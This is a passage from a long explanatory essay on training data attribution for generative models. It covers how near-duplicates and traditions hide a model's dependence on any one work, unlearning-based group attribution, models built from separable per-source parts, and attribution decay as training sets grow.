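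The last row of the table suggests a way to detect redundancy. A record usually influences its own prediction far more than any other record does, unless it has near-duplicates, which influence the prediction almost as much. The researchers computed the ratio of self-influence to the largest influence from another record for 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, while another image's influence on it was 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs for the five images with the next-lowest ratios.

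The ratio can show that a work has a close substitute, but not how many it has. It may also stop working for a large tradition, because each work's influence could be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

### Repeats that are not exact

Members of a tradition usually repeat one another with changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied how much these changes matter by inserting invented 100-token passages into books and fine-tuning a language model on the books. They measured how well the model's losses separated the inserted passages from similar ones it had never seen, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. A passage inserted once scored 0.59, and one inserted ten times scored 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each, it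 was 0.68, still higher than for a single copy.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) compared how much altered and exact copies of a text add to memorization. Across four small language models, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added about 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

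Paraphrases written by other language models counted as 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording counted for more. A copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random, which can garble the meaning, still counted as 0.43. The researchers conclude that this kind of memory depends mostly on shared wording. *Hubble* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to wording. After as few as four duplications, models began to prefer the version of a sentence they had been trained on over a paraphrase.

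On this evidence, the stock phrases of a tradition are much more redundant than its themes. But the experiments measured memory of particular passages, and a model might learn a convention, such as ending a story with a twist, from works that share hardly any phrases. The models were also small, and the researchers say that larger ones trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

For *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German and compared the gradients of the different versions. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, they were consistently more alike. The paper calls two documents effective duplicates if their gradients are similar enough, so a pair can be duplicates for one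 model and not for another.

They also estimate how many independent documents a redundant collection is worth. For n documents spread evenly over K meanings, a simplified calculation gives

effective number = n / (1 + r(n − 1)/K)

where r is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning and not from wording. Take 100 retellings of one story, so that K is 1. If r is 0.1, they are worth about nine independent documents, and if r is 0.5, about two. These values of r are only illustrations, but they show how the same retellings could each seem less important in a more capable model. Redundancy also increases with the size of the collection. Among up to 100 million web documents, the closest match to a typical document became more similar faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. This is one conjectured reason why removing any one artist changes a generated image less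 as the training set grows.

Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients, not the effects of removing documents. Their results are compatible with those of Shilov and colleagues, because a model could learn the same facts from a text and its translation while memorizing the exact wording of only one.

### What a model could have guessed

A model can also produce a sentence from its training data because the sentence is easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The murder was committed by" and continues with "John Doe". The model may have memorized that text, or it may predict "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name.

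Their test splits a training passage into an opening p and a continuation s. It counts the passage as memorized only if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition means the model is reasonably likely to produce the continuation after this opening, and the second means it is much more likely to do so after this opening than after others. To estimate P(s), the researchers averaged over 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. With the largest models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

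This test needs no retraining, and in a small check on 50 passages its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. The cut-off n is harder to justify, because the researchers set it at the average ratio for a sample of easily predicted continuations, which does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorization from ordinary predictability by testing comparable text that the model cannot have seen. One language model reproduced ten-token endings from newer Wikipedia entries about 24% as often as endings from the entries in its training data, so roughly a quarter of what looked like memorization was ordinary predictability.

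Neither test shows that a predictable output is independent of the training data. In the small check, one continuation was a phrase like "United States of America", which appears about 500 times in the data. A model can predict it after many openings because so many passages contain it. Failing the test by Tiwari and colleagues is evidence against dependence on one particular passage, but we would expect that result if the model depends on a tradition.

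### How to read a low score

A low score from retraining means that the model would behave much the same if only that work were removed from the training data. An artist who wants a model to stop imitating them would therefore achieve little by having one such drawing deleted. The low score does not show that the model learned nothing from the drawing, or that it could still imitate the artist if their other drawings were removed too.

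A score can be low because the work is irrelevant to the output, because other works can replace it, or because the model failed to learn it. Zhang and colleagues found low memorization scores for their hardest texts, because even the models trained on those texts predicted them badly. In the threshold example, a document has an effect only when exactly 19 others contain the motif. It scores zero when more or fewer do.

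We can check whether a work is irrelevant or just replaceable by removing its likely substitutes and measuring its effect again. The effect may grow if the work is replaceable, but should stay negligible if it is irrelevant. Memorization tests are similarly one-sided. Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage that fails their test may still be memorized, since the model might reproduce it in response to another prompt.

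A high score is stronger evidence, but it partly reflects how unusual the work is. A cartoonist imitated by dozens of others could score lower than one nobody imitated, because the imitations stay in the training data when the originals are removed. Single-example scores can therefore be lower for the artists who did most to shape a tradition.

### Removing or clustering the copies first

Deleting duplicates before training doesn't solve this problem, because it produces a different model. If a developer kept only one of the 100 documents in the threshold example, the new model would never learn the motif, and its scores could not explain an output of the original model.

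Clustering leaves the training data unchanged. A program groups the documents that repeat one another, and the researcher scores each cluster as a whole. This avoids over-counting near-duplicates, a problem with summed scores that *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also notes. It also solves the threshold problem if all 100 documents end up in the same cluster. But the program may miss some of them, perhaps because their authors reworded the motif. The cluster still gets the full effect if 19 are missing, but scores zero if 20 are. If the program splits the documents into two clusters of 50, both score zero.

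The cluster's boundary matters almost as much when learning is gradual. In the one-parameter model with 100 works of value 1, removing a cluster of 90 has only 14% of the effect of removing all 100, because the model still learns most of the same thing from the other 10. Removing a cluster of 99 has 73% of the effect.

Programs differ greatly in what they count as a duplicate. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied two methods to the same 13,197 messages from chatbot users. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates. A looser method, which matched messages that shared about 90% of their three-word sequences, flagged 31.32%. Other studies use other cut-offs, such as 80% of five-token sequences in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

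Common cleaning methods miss many inexact repeats. Some developers delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears twice, but Shilov and colleagues (2026) showed that changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage is enough to prevent the deletion. They chose 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage also had an estimated 4,000 inexact copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting exact 50-token repeats would have left about 2,500 copies within 20 edits.

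Many of these repeats came from templates, such as the one shared by Wikipedia articles about French communes. The articles about other villages get in the way when someone is tracing a fact about one village, but they are the relevant tradition when someone is asking where a model learned to write an encyclopedia entry about a village.

Another approach is to score smaller pieces of text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used a benchmark that changes one property of the training data at a time and found that redundancy makes attribution methods perform worse. Scoring individual tokens and combining the highest scores improved the results. Token-level scoring may help find the relevant documents, but someone still has to decide which of them belong together.

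The slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* recommend choosing a definition of membership in the training data that fits the consequences we care about. The same advice applies to choosing clusters. A complaint that a model copied one cartoon calls for a cluster of that cartoon and its close copies, while a claim about the New Yorker's style needs a much wider one that includes imitators. For a tradition, measuring the effect at several boundaries would be more informative than choosing one. If removing Loper's cartoons alone had little effect, but removing them together with their imitations had a large one, we would know that the imitations had been hiding the model's dependence on that style.

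## How can the effect of a whole group be measured directly?

The most direct way to measure a group's effect is to retrain the model without the group, which is called leave-one-group-out retraining. This method does not assume that the effects of individual examples add up, and near-duplicates do not distort the result as long as all of them are in the group.

Removing a group shrinks the training set, so the model gets fewer updates in each pass through the data, and this could change the model regardless of which examples were removed. Murata and colleagues controlled for this when they retrained an image generator, leaving out in turn each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as horses or ships. They had the model trained on all ten classes skip one random class in every pass, so that all the models got the same amount of training. They also used the same random noise to score a picture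 under every model, because the score varies with the noise.

The effect of removing a group of examples can depend more on what they have in common than on how many there are. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, deleted a random 40% of a model's training images and retrained it from scratch. Starting from the same noise, the new model produced images strikingly similar to the old ones. Unlike deleting every picture of a horse, a random deletion leaves plenty of examples of every kind of image.

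The obstacle to retraining is computing time. Retraining for the ten CIFAR-10 classes took about 207 hours on one high-end graphics processor, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Researchers have tried to avoid retraining either by altering a finished model to resemble a retrained one, or by building the model from parts that they can remove later.

### Unlearning one group at a time

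Murata and colleagues' method, GUDA, alters a finished model. It starts from the full model and makes one copy per group. Each copy then goes through unlearning, further training meant to make it behave as if it had never seen the group. The loss for this training has two terms:

loss = forget term + λ × preserve term

The preserve term penalises the copy for departing from the full model's predictions on the remaining images, and λ sets how much that counts. The forget term takes an image from the group, say a horse, adds noise, and trains the copy to turn the noisy horse into something like the remaining images closest to it. Each remaining image x gets a weight proportional to

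exp(−‖noisy image − a·x‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise and a is the factor by which the noising process scales the original image. The weight reflects how likely it is that the noisy image came from x. A noisy horse might therefore turn into a deer or a dog.

A model trained without horses would learn to do the same thing, because only other animals could explain the noisy image. The exact form of this unlearning has the same objective as retraining without the group. GUDA approximates it by using only the ten nearest images, leaving out a correction for the fact that noisy horses are not typical noisy images, and training for 20 passes instead of 2,400. Nobody has proved a limit on the resulting error, so the researchers checked the results against retraining.

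A group's score is how much the picture's ELBO (the stand-in for log-probability introduced earlier) drops from the full model to the unlearned copy. The copies can be reused to score new pictures. Making ten of them took just over an hour, and scoring a new picture took 1.6 seconds.

For the CIFAR-10 test, the researchers generated 2,048 pictures and checked how often the class ranked most important by each method matched the one found by retraining. Random guessing would match 10% of the time. DAS, D-TRAK and TRAK are gradient-based methods that score single images, so the researchers combined those scores by class. They averaged the DAS scores, which gives the same ranking as summing them because each class has 5,000 images.

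| Method | Same first choice as retraining | Rank correlation over all ten classes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 hours |
| DAS, averaged | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 hours |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | under a minute |
| D-TRAK, summed | 60.9% | 0.258 | 31 hours |
| TRAK, summed | 11.8% | 0.030 | 31 hours |
| Retraining | | | 208 hours |

GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining, but it led DAS by about 23 pictures out of 2,048. With a slower, more exact estimate of the log-probability in place of the ELBO, the lead shrank to 64.5% for GUDA against 63.9% for DAS, and DAS did better on the full ranking. The test is good evidence that unlearning saves time, but only weak evidence that it beats combining single scores.

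None of the methods reproduced the full ranking well. This may be partly because a picture of a ship hardly depends on frogs or horses, so the smaller effects are too close together to rank. The reference is also uncertain. The researchers retrained only one model per class, so some of the disagreement could come from random variation between training runs. When they scored the same retrained models with the ELBO and with the more exact estimate, the top class matched for only 68.3% of the pictures. Even retraining may therefore not show clearly which class a picture depends on most.

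The results also depend on how well the unlearning is done. With 10 passes instead of 20, agreement fell to 61.0%, and with a different forget term it was 61.9%. Murata and colleagues could tell which version worked best by comparing each with retrained models, which isn't possible when a model is too large to retrain.

The GUDA researchers also tested groups that contain mistakes. They moved 5% of the images in each class to other classes at random and retrained with the altered classes. GUDA still ranked the same class first as retraining did in 67.3% of cases. This suggests that GUDA can tolerate occasional random errors, but mistakes at the edge of a tradition are unlikely to be random. The works most likely to be put in the wrong group are imitations, which are also the works best able to replace the ones removed.

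### Removing a style along with its prompts

If an image generator takes written prompts, removing all the Cubist images from its training data also removes the prompts that describe Cubism. The method above turns a noisy image into similar images that remain in the data, but none of those images has a Cubist prompt.

Murata and colleagues solve this with substitute prompts. They keep the subject of the original prompt and swap its style words for those of a remaining style, usually a similar one. In one example, they take the prompt for an image in a style called Abstractionism and replace words such as "energetic" and "dynamic forms" with "grayscale", "sketchy" and "soft shading". They then train the copy to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the substitute. This assumes that the retrained model would treat an unfamiliar style description much like the nearest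 style in its training data.

They tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they fine-tuned on 60 styles with 400 images each. They measured the effects of 16 styles on 320 generated pictures, using prompts that described a style's look without naming it. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most important style for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and 6.3% for guessing. Agreement was 44.7% when the substitute prompts used randomly chosen styles and 40.0% when the researchers just deleted the style words. GUDA took about 9 hours and retraining took 46, a much smaller saving than on CIFAR-10.

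A third method unlearns the generated picture, rather than a group of training images, and checks which training images the model then handles worse. It agreed with retraining on only 4.7% of the pictures. Serrà and colleagues developed a more accurate version for scoring single images. This approach needs a new round of unlearning for every generated picture, whereas GUDA needs one for every group. Its scores for single images still have to be combined into a group score.

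The style test did not include DAS, the method that had nearly matched GUDA on CIFAR-10, so it is still unclear whether unlearning a whole style beats combining good scores for individual images. Murata and colleagues also fine-tuned each "retrained" model from the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of training it from scratch. That copy had already been trained on a huge collection of web images, which very likely included Cubist and Dadaist works, two of the 16 styles tested. The scores therefore measure the effect of adding 400 images of a style, not how much the model depends on that style overall.

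Unlike GUDA, retraining can also measure the effects of overlapping groups, such as New Yorker cartoons and ink drawings. But every New Yorker cartoon drawn in ink would contribute to both effects, so they could not be treated as separate shares of credit.

### A generator with one part per source

Several of the same researchers have since designed an image generator that makes exact removal possible without retraining. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, start with a base model whose parameters never change. For each source they train a LoRA, a small set of adjustments to those parameters, on that source's images alone. To draw a picture for a prompt c, the generator uses the parameters

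θ₀ + w₁(c)Δ₁ + w₂(c)Δ₂ + …

where θ₀ is the base model, Δ₁ is the first source's set of adjustments, and w₁(c) is the weight that the prompt gives it. To remove a source, one drops its component and recalculates the weights of the others.

The researchers prove that the resulting model produces exactly the same pictures as one built without that source, under three conditions. The base model and all other shared settings must stay the same whichever sources are included. Each component may depend on data from its own source but from no other. The rule that combines the components may use only the prompt, the state of the unfinished picture, the shared settings and the components that are present.

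Choosing the weights is the difficult part. Giving every source an equal weight satisfies the conditions, but it dilutes the relevant sources with irrelevant ones. A selector trained on all the sources would choose better, but it would keep what it had learned from a source after that source's removal. Murata and colleagues instead calculate a relevance score, r, from each source's own captions. It shows how much better a piece of the prompt fits those captions than it fits a set of generic ones. The pieces are the whole prompt, each word and each pair of neighbouring words. For each piece,

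share of source g = r_g / (w₀ + sum of r over all available sources)

A source's weight is its largest share of any piece. The constant w₀, which was 30 in the image-generation experiments, keeps the weights near zero when no source fits, so the image stays close to what the base model would generate.

Suppose two artists both score 270 for the same piece of a prompt and everyone else scores zero. Each artist gets 270/570, or 0.47. If one of them withdraws, the other's share rises to 270/300, or 0.90.

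For the main test, the researchers invented nine sources (four artists and five characters) and generated all their images with AI. Each prompt named a character in a setting that two of the artists had covered, and a picture counted as a success if it showed that character in either artist's style. The best version succeeded 64% of the time and the simplest version 50%. Earlier designs that meet the same conditions reached at most 26%, and a single LoRA trained on all nine sources reached 21%.

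The researchers also compared the pictures generated after removing a source with those from a separately assembled model that had never included it. For each of seven ways of combining the components, the pictures were bit-for-bit identical in all 72 cases. The check reused the remaining components without retraining them, so it tested only the combining step. The way the components are built implies that they would also come out the same if retrained.

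A selector trained on all the sources failed this kind of check. Removing a source unrelated to the prompt left pictures that differed from the correct ones by more than the same removal changed the pictures in the exact design. Keeping each source's data in its own component is therefore not enough if the choice between components depends on data from all the sources.

### Exact removal and redundant sources

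Measuring the exact effect of removing one source can still miss dependence on a group. Of 115 successful pictures, 76 remained successful after one of the two suitable artists was removed, because the other took that artist's place. The researchers then added near-duplicates of two characters. With all sources present, the right character appeared in 75% of the pictures. Removing one of the two near-identical sources left the figure at 73% or 76%, while removing both reduced it to zero.

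They also measured the model's denoising loss on a fixed picture, which rises when the model accounts for the picture less well. Removing one twin raised this loss by about 0.0047 and removing both raised it by 0.013, so the two separate effects add up to less than three quarters of the joint effect. Yet sums of exact single removals had a linear datamodeling score of 0.81 on the test described earlier, which ranks the outputs of models trained on random subsets. So a method can do well on that test and still fail to show that a character depends entirely on a pair of sources.

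With this design, researchers can test all 512 possible subsets of nine sources without additional training. But they have to recalculate the weights after each removal. When the researchers removed one twin and left the other's weight unchanged, the character appeared in only 3% of pictures, not 75%, which would wrongly suggest that each twin was essential.

The guarantee does not cover the base model. If the base model was trained on an artist's drawings, or on imitations of them, it retains what it learned from them after the artist's component is removed. The experiments avoid this problem by using made-up sources, but it would arise for real artists whose work is online. For a style as widely copied as the New Yorker's, a component would measure what one portfolio adds to what the base model has already learned of the tradition.

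### Language models with separable parts

The same idea works for text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a language model with 37 billion parameters as a mixture of experts. In this kind of network, a router selects which of several parallel blocks, called experts, process each token. Every data owner starts from the same frozen public model and trains one expert next to it, along with a list of numbers that the router uses to recognise text suited to that expert. Dropping the expert and its list removes that owner's data.

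The researchers simulated seven private collections, including news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. Some of these are much closer to a tradition or a community than a single artist's portfolio is. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

Dropping the news expert shows only what the news collection contributed, which may be a small part of what the model learned from journalism. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news from the public model's training data, but that model still scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. On writing poems, the public model scored 47.8 and the complete model 62.2. Most of the ability to write news seems to come from outside the news collection, perhaps from articles that the classifier missed or from pages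 that quote the news.

Whether removal is exact depends on the router. In the main version, the researchers tuned the router after combining the experts, using public documents that a classifier chose for their resemblance to each owner's private data. Murata and colleagues point out that the tuned router therefore depends on the owners' data, so removing one expert no longer meets their conditions for exact removal. They have not measured how much this changes the results. The version without tuning does meet the conditions, and it scored 51.3 on average instead of 52.4, so exact removal seems to lower the score only slightly here.

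Keeping the data apart can also lower performance. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation but 51.5 with twice as much.

One expert per source becomes impractical with millions of sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, therefore train a single model in which some neurons are active for every source and others only for certain sources. Each layer they modified has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called "sinks". Each source uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the source's name, so two sources share only one or two sinks on average.

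No one specifies where the model stores each fact. If only one source contains a fact, that source's sinks learn it quickly because few other sources interfere with them, whereas the shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every source. Once the sinks predict the fact well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. Facts that many sources repeat do accumulate in the shared neurons.

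The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a source. To remove an article, they switched on the most similar article's sinks instead of its own. The model then lost most facts that only the removed article contained, but kept facts that also appeared in other articles or that it could infer from them. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged facts in related articles about as much as facts in the target article. These methods would be a poor basis for attribution, because they would attribute to one article facts that the model learned from related articles.

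In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books formed one source alongside 5,000 clusters of web pages. Given the opening line of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the books' sinks on and about a city council with them off. With the sinks off, its loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model trained only on the web pages. Both models could still learn from any fan writing and reviews on those pages, so the experiment removed only the effect of the books themselves.

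This design suits individual articles better than traditions, because the model stores what many sources share in neurons that stay on when any source's sinks are switched off. If someone switched off the sinks of every ghost story in a collection, the model would lose details of particular stories but would probably still know how ghost stories go, whereas a model retrained without any ghost stories might not. To get the same result by switching off sinks, the developer would have to label all the ghost stories as one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. They suggest attributing outputs to a source by comparing what the model produces with that source's sinks on and off, but they have not yet shown that this is reliable.

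### Which works should go?

Retraining and unlearning can remove any set of works, even one chosen after training. A model built from separable parts lets you remove only the sources that the developer defined in advance, individually or in combination. Both approaches require someone to decide which works to remove.

In *Style-Aware Generative Models*, the essayist Gwern (2026) uses the *Mona Lisa* to show how retraining can mislead. If a developer removed the painting from the training data but kept all its parodies, the retrained model could probably still produce something almost identical, for instance by combining a *Simpsons* parody with what it has learned of Leonardo's style. Retraining would correctly show that the painting is redundant as training data. Gwern calls this "the right answer to the wrong question", because people who ask about credit want to know how much worse the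 model would be if Leonardo had never painted it.

Gwern also rejects visual similarity as a substitute, since two people may think of the same *Simpsons* parody independently.

The proposed remedy is to remove the *Mona Lisa*'s descendants along with it. A program would first learn to place artworks by date as well as by appearance, so that each work lies near its likely predecessors and successors. It would then use these positions to infer a tree of influence, in which later works cannot influence earlier ones. The developer would delete the painting and everything descended from it, then train a new model on what is left. If that removed too much of Western art, the developer could instead keep the works but reduce their weight in training, so that direct copies count for almost nothing and paintings that merely use oils count almost fully.

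The one-parameter model from earlier shows how much depends on these weights. Let one of its four works of value 1 be the original and the other three its imitations:

| What happens to the three imitations when the original goes | Rise in loss on a new work of value 1 |
|---|---|
| They keep their full weight | 0.042 |
| They keep a quarter of their weight | 0.215 |
| They go too | 0.320 |

The original can look almost eight times as important in the last row as in the first, although the full model and the test are the same. Each row correctly measures a different effect. The GUDA paper (Murata et al.) likewise says that reweighting data gives a different measure of influence from removing it.

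Nobody has yet built the system Gwern describes. It would need reliable creation dates, which art databases often have but images collected from the web often lack. It would also need a way to distinguish influence from coincidence, because dates only rule out a later work influencing an earlier one. If the second of two independent *Simpsons* parodies appeared a year after the first, the program could easily list it as a descendant. Gwern expects the tree to be overconfident and suggests treating surprising links as either errors to fix or leads for art historians. That may be good enough for research, but it is a weak basis for deciding whom to pay. Records of who taught, collected or cited whom would help check the tree.

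Gwern suggests repeating the whole process on resampled versions of the training set to get a range. For illustration, the model might be 12% worse, with an uncertainty of 4% to 19%. A range like that would take many training runs for a single painting. Unlearning could reduce the computation needed, though researchers have tested it against retraining only on small models and fine-tuned styles.

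Deleting descendants also leaves out the art that would have been made in their place. Without the *Mona Lisa*, the people who parodied it would probably have parodied another famous painting, and Leonardo's followers would still have painted portraits. The reduced training collection contains none of those works, so the comparison may well exaggerate the painting's importance. Gwern also imagines using the tree to generate alternative histories of art, which could in principle supply the missing works, but the painting's measured influence would then depend partly on a program's guesses about them.

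## Does an image still depend on any one artist when the training set is large?

As an image generator's training set grows, removing any one artist from it tends to change the generated pictures less. Zheng Dai and David Gifford, computer scientists at MIT, call this attribution decay. They found it using generators built so that they could remove a source exactly, without retraining. They introduced the idea in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), followed it with a longer preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), and published a larger study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026.

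### One code word per artist

The generator is an ensemble of diffusion models. At each step of making a picture, every model predicts the noise to remove, and the ensemble uses the average prediction.

Each source has a code word, a string of 0s and 1s with one position for each member. A member trains on a source's images only if the code word has a 1 in that member's position. All code words contain the same number of 1s. With six members and three 1s, three artists might have these:

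| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Member 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artist B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Artist C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We remove artist A by switching off members 1, 2 and 3. The other three were not trained on A's work, but member 4 was trained on B's, and members 5 and 6 were trained on C's. This works for any pair of artists because their code words are different but have the same number of 1s. Each code word therefore has a 1 somewhere the other has a 0, so removing one artist always leaves at least one member trained on the other.

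An ensemble with few members can cover many sources. Six members allow 20 code words, and 22 members allow 705,432 code words with eleven 1s each. Dai and Gifford trained 22 models for a collection of 50,000 works by 2,108 artists. Retraining without each artist in turn would have required 2,109 models.

The art ensembles also worked on compressed images, and the program that compressed them stayed on throughout. It came from Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on a vast amount of data that may have included some of the same pictures. Dai and Gifford avoided this problem in some of their face ensembles by training their own compressor on separate photographs.

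### The counterfactual radius

To test a picture, Dai and Gifford generate it again from the same starting noise with each source removed in turn. This gives one alternative picture per source. They then calculate

counterfactual radius = largest distance between the picture and any of its alternatives

A large radius means that at least one removal changed the picture a lot. If the radius is zero, no removal changed the picture at all, and Dai and Gifford call the picture unattributable.

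Exact zeros are rare. In the preprint, they turned up in 14 of 3,731 pictures from an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white. That ensemble was also unusual because each of its 20 members had trained on only about a tenth of the data. It had 190 sources, which is the number of ways to choose two members out of 20, so each removal presumably switched off only two members.

Pictures with continuous shades will almost never come out identical, so Dai and Gifford call a picture nearly unattributable if its radius is below some threshold. They say the right threshold and measure of distance depend on the purpose. If removing Brendan Loper's cartoons made the name BLOPER vanish from the corner of a drawing, the pixel distance might be small, but Loper would probably care about the difference.

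### How the radius shrinks

The preprint covers 23 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius fell by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in training images. This trend was very clear for distances between pixels (p below 10⁻⁸). It was weaker for four other measures meant to be closer to human perception. Two of these gave p-values of 0.0002 and 0.02, but the other two gave 0.06 and 0.14, which miss the usual cut-off of 0.05.

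MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the journal study. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. They removed single images, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. The radius again shrank along an inverse power law as the training sets grew, and the trend was statistically significant for differences in both pixels and meaning.

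They also tested other explanations for the decay. One image is a smaller share of a larger training set, so they held the removed share constant, and the decay persisted. It also persisted when they fixed the number of passes through the data, and in models that generate images from text prompts or class labels.

How much an image depends on any one artist varies from picture to picture. *When AI art has no author* (Gordon 2026), the version of the announcement on MIT's news site, shows a portrait from a model trained on the work of 744 artists next to versions made without one artist or another, and they all look much the same. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary by the image-licensing specialist Paul Melcher, reports a different case from the journal article, in which a model had learned from 1,336 artworks and removing everything by the fifteenth-century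 painter Robert Campin changed the picture substantially. In the preprint, one collection has exactly 1,336 works and 744 artists, so both pictures probably come from models trained on the same art, though only one depended heavily on a single painter. With 50,000 artworks, according to Kaptur, removing everything by Thomas Jones left a picture essentially unchanged, even though the training image closest to it was by Jones.

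### Is switching off members as good as retraining?

Murata and colleagues point out that retraining without an artist would produce a full ensemble, while switching off the members trained on that artist's work leaves a smaller one. In most of the preprint's ensembles, each member was trained on about half the data, so removing any artist switches off about half the members.

The new picture therefore reflects both the artist's absence and the loss of about 11 members. Losing those members also changes how much the other artists count. In the six-member example, three of the original six members trained on B's work, but only one of the remaining three did. The share trained on C's work rises from a half to two thirds.

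If a picture hardly changes, that is good evidence that the artist made little difference to it, unless another change happened to cancel out the artist's effect. A picture that does change is harder to interpret, because something other than the artist may have caused the change.

Dai and Gifford compared the two methods in the preprint, using 384 small images that each counted as a source. They trained one ensemble of 16 members and 385 ordinary models, one on all the images and 384 that each left out a different image. An ensemble and an ordinary model generate different pictures, so the researchers could not compare the results picture by picture. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image in 272 cases when they switched off ensemble members and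 in 283 when they retrained. Chance would give about 159. On a second data set, the counts were 296 and 306.

The two methods are therefore about equally related to visual similarity, but they may still attribute the same picture to different training images.

The journal study tested for the decay by retraining. MIT reports that Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models and still found the decay, so it is not just a side effect of switching off ensemble members. According to Kaptur, these models were small and trained on subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits. For the larger collections, the only evidence comes from ensembles.

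### The most similar image is often not an influential one

People usually argue that a generator copied a picture by putting the two side by side. In a preprint, Dai and Gifford tested whether the training image that looks most like a generated picture also has an unusually large effect on it. They removed the source of the closest match and ranked the resulting change against the changes from removing each of the other sources. With small training sets, the closest match usually ranked high, but its rank approached random as the sets grew. In a set of 8,192 digits, some training images looked very much like the generated ones, yet removing them made no visible difference.

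Kaptur reports that the journal article expresses this as a "false attribution rate" for matching by similarity, which approaches 100% as training sets grow. Much of that rate may follow from the decay in individual images' effects. When no single image has much effect, the ranking of effects depends largely on noise, including which members each removal happens to switch off. A mismatch then does not mean that some other image was the real cause.

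A close match can still identify the right group of training images. When a generator has learned from hundreds of similar 7s, the nearest one may have had no measurable effect, but it correctly indicates that the model drew on 7s. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, visual similarity and retraining identified the same class as most important for 66% of the pictures.

Dai and Gifford also warn against treating agreement with visual similarity as a sign that an approximate method is accurate. To save time, they tried a shortcut that measures how the picture starts to change as each member's weight changes, then extrapolates in a straight line to estimate the effect of switching that member off. Influence functions use the same first-order approximation. In the test with 1,024 pictures, the shortcut's eight top-ranked images overlapped with the eight most similar ones 838 times, compared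 with 272 for actually switching members off, so someone judging by eye would have trusted the shortcut more.

### From "no single artist" to "no artists"

In MIT's announcement, Dai reasonably argues that if removing each piece of data in turn never changes the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. In the same announcement, Gifford asks how authors would be paid when an output "isn't attributable to anything on the internet." That is a much bigger claim, and removing sources one at a time cannot establish it. In the example of the ghost-story motif, the model could not have learned the motif without the group of documents, even though no single document mattered.

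Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not test removing several sources together. The 2,108 artists form more than two million pairs. The design also would not allow much larger removals, because each additional artist switches off about half the remaining ensemble members, so 22 members become 11, then five or six, then about three. After five artists there would probably be none. To remove a tradition with dozens of artists, the researchers would have to give them all the same code word before training, and train a new ensemble for each definition of who belongs to the tradition.

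In the preprint, the researchers also treated each of the ten classes in a data set as a single source, such as every handwritten 3 or every picture of a pullover. Removing a class generally made the generator produce that class less often, and by a similar amount whether the researchers switched off members or retrained. But a model retrained without pullovers seemed to make more of them, probably because the program that sorted the pictures confused pullovers with shirts and dresses.

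The same preprint reports generated pictures that no single training image affects, and classes that the generator produces less often once their images are removed from the training set. These findings are compatible, and two other studies help explain why.

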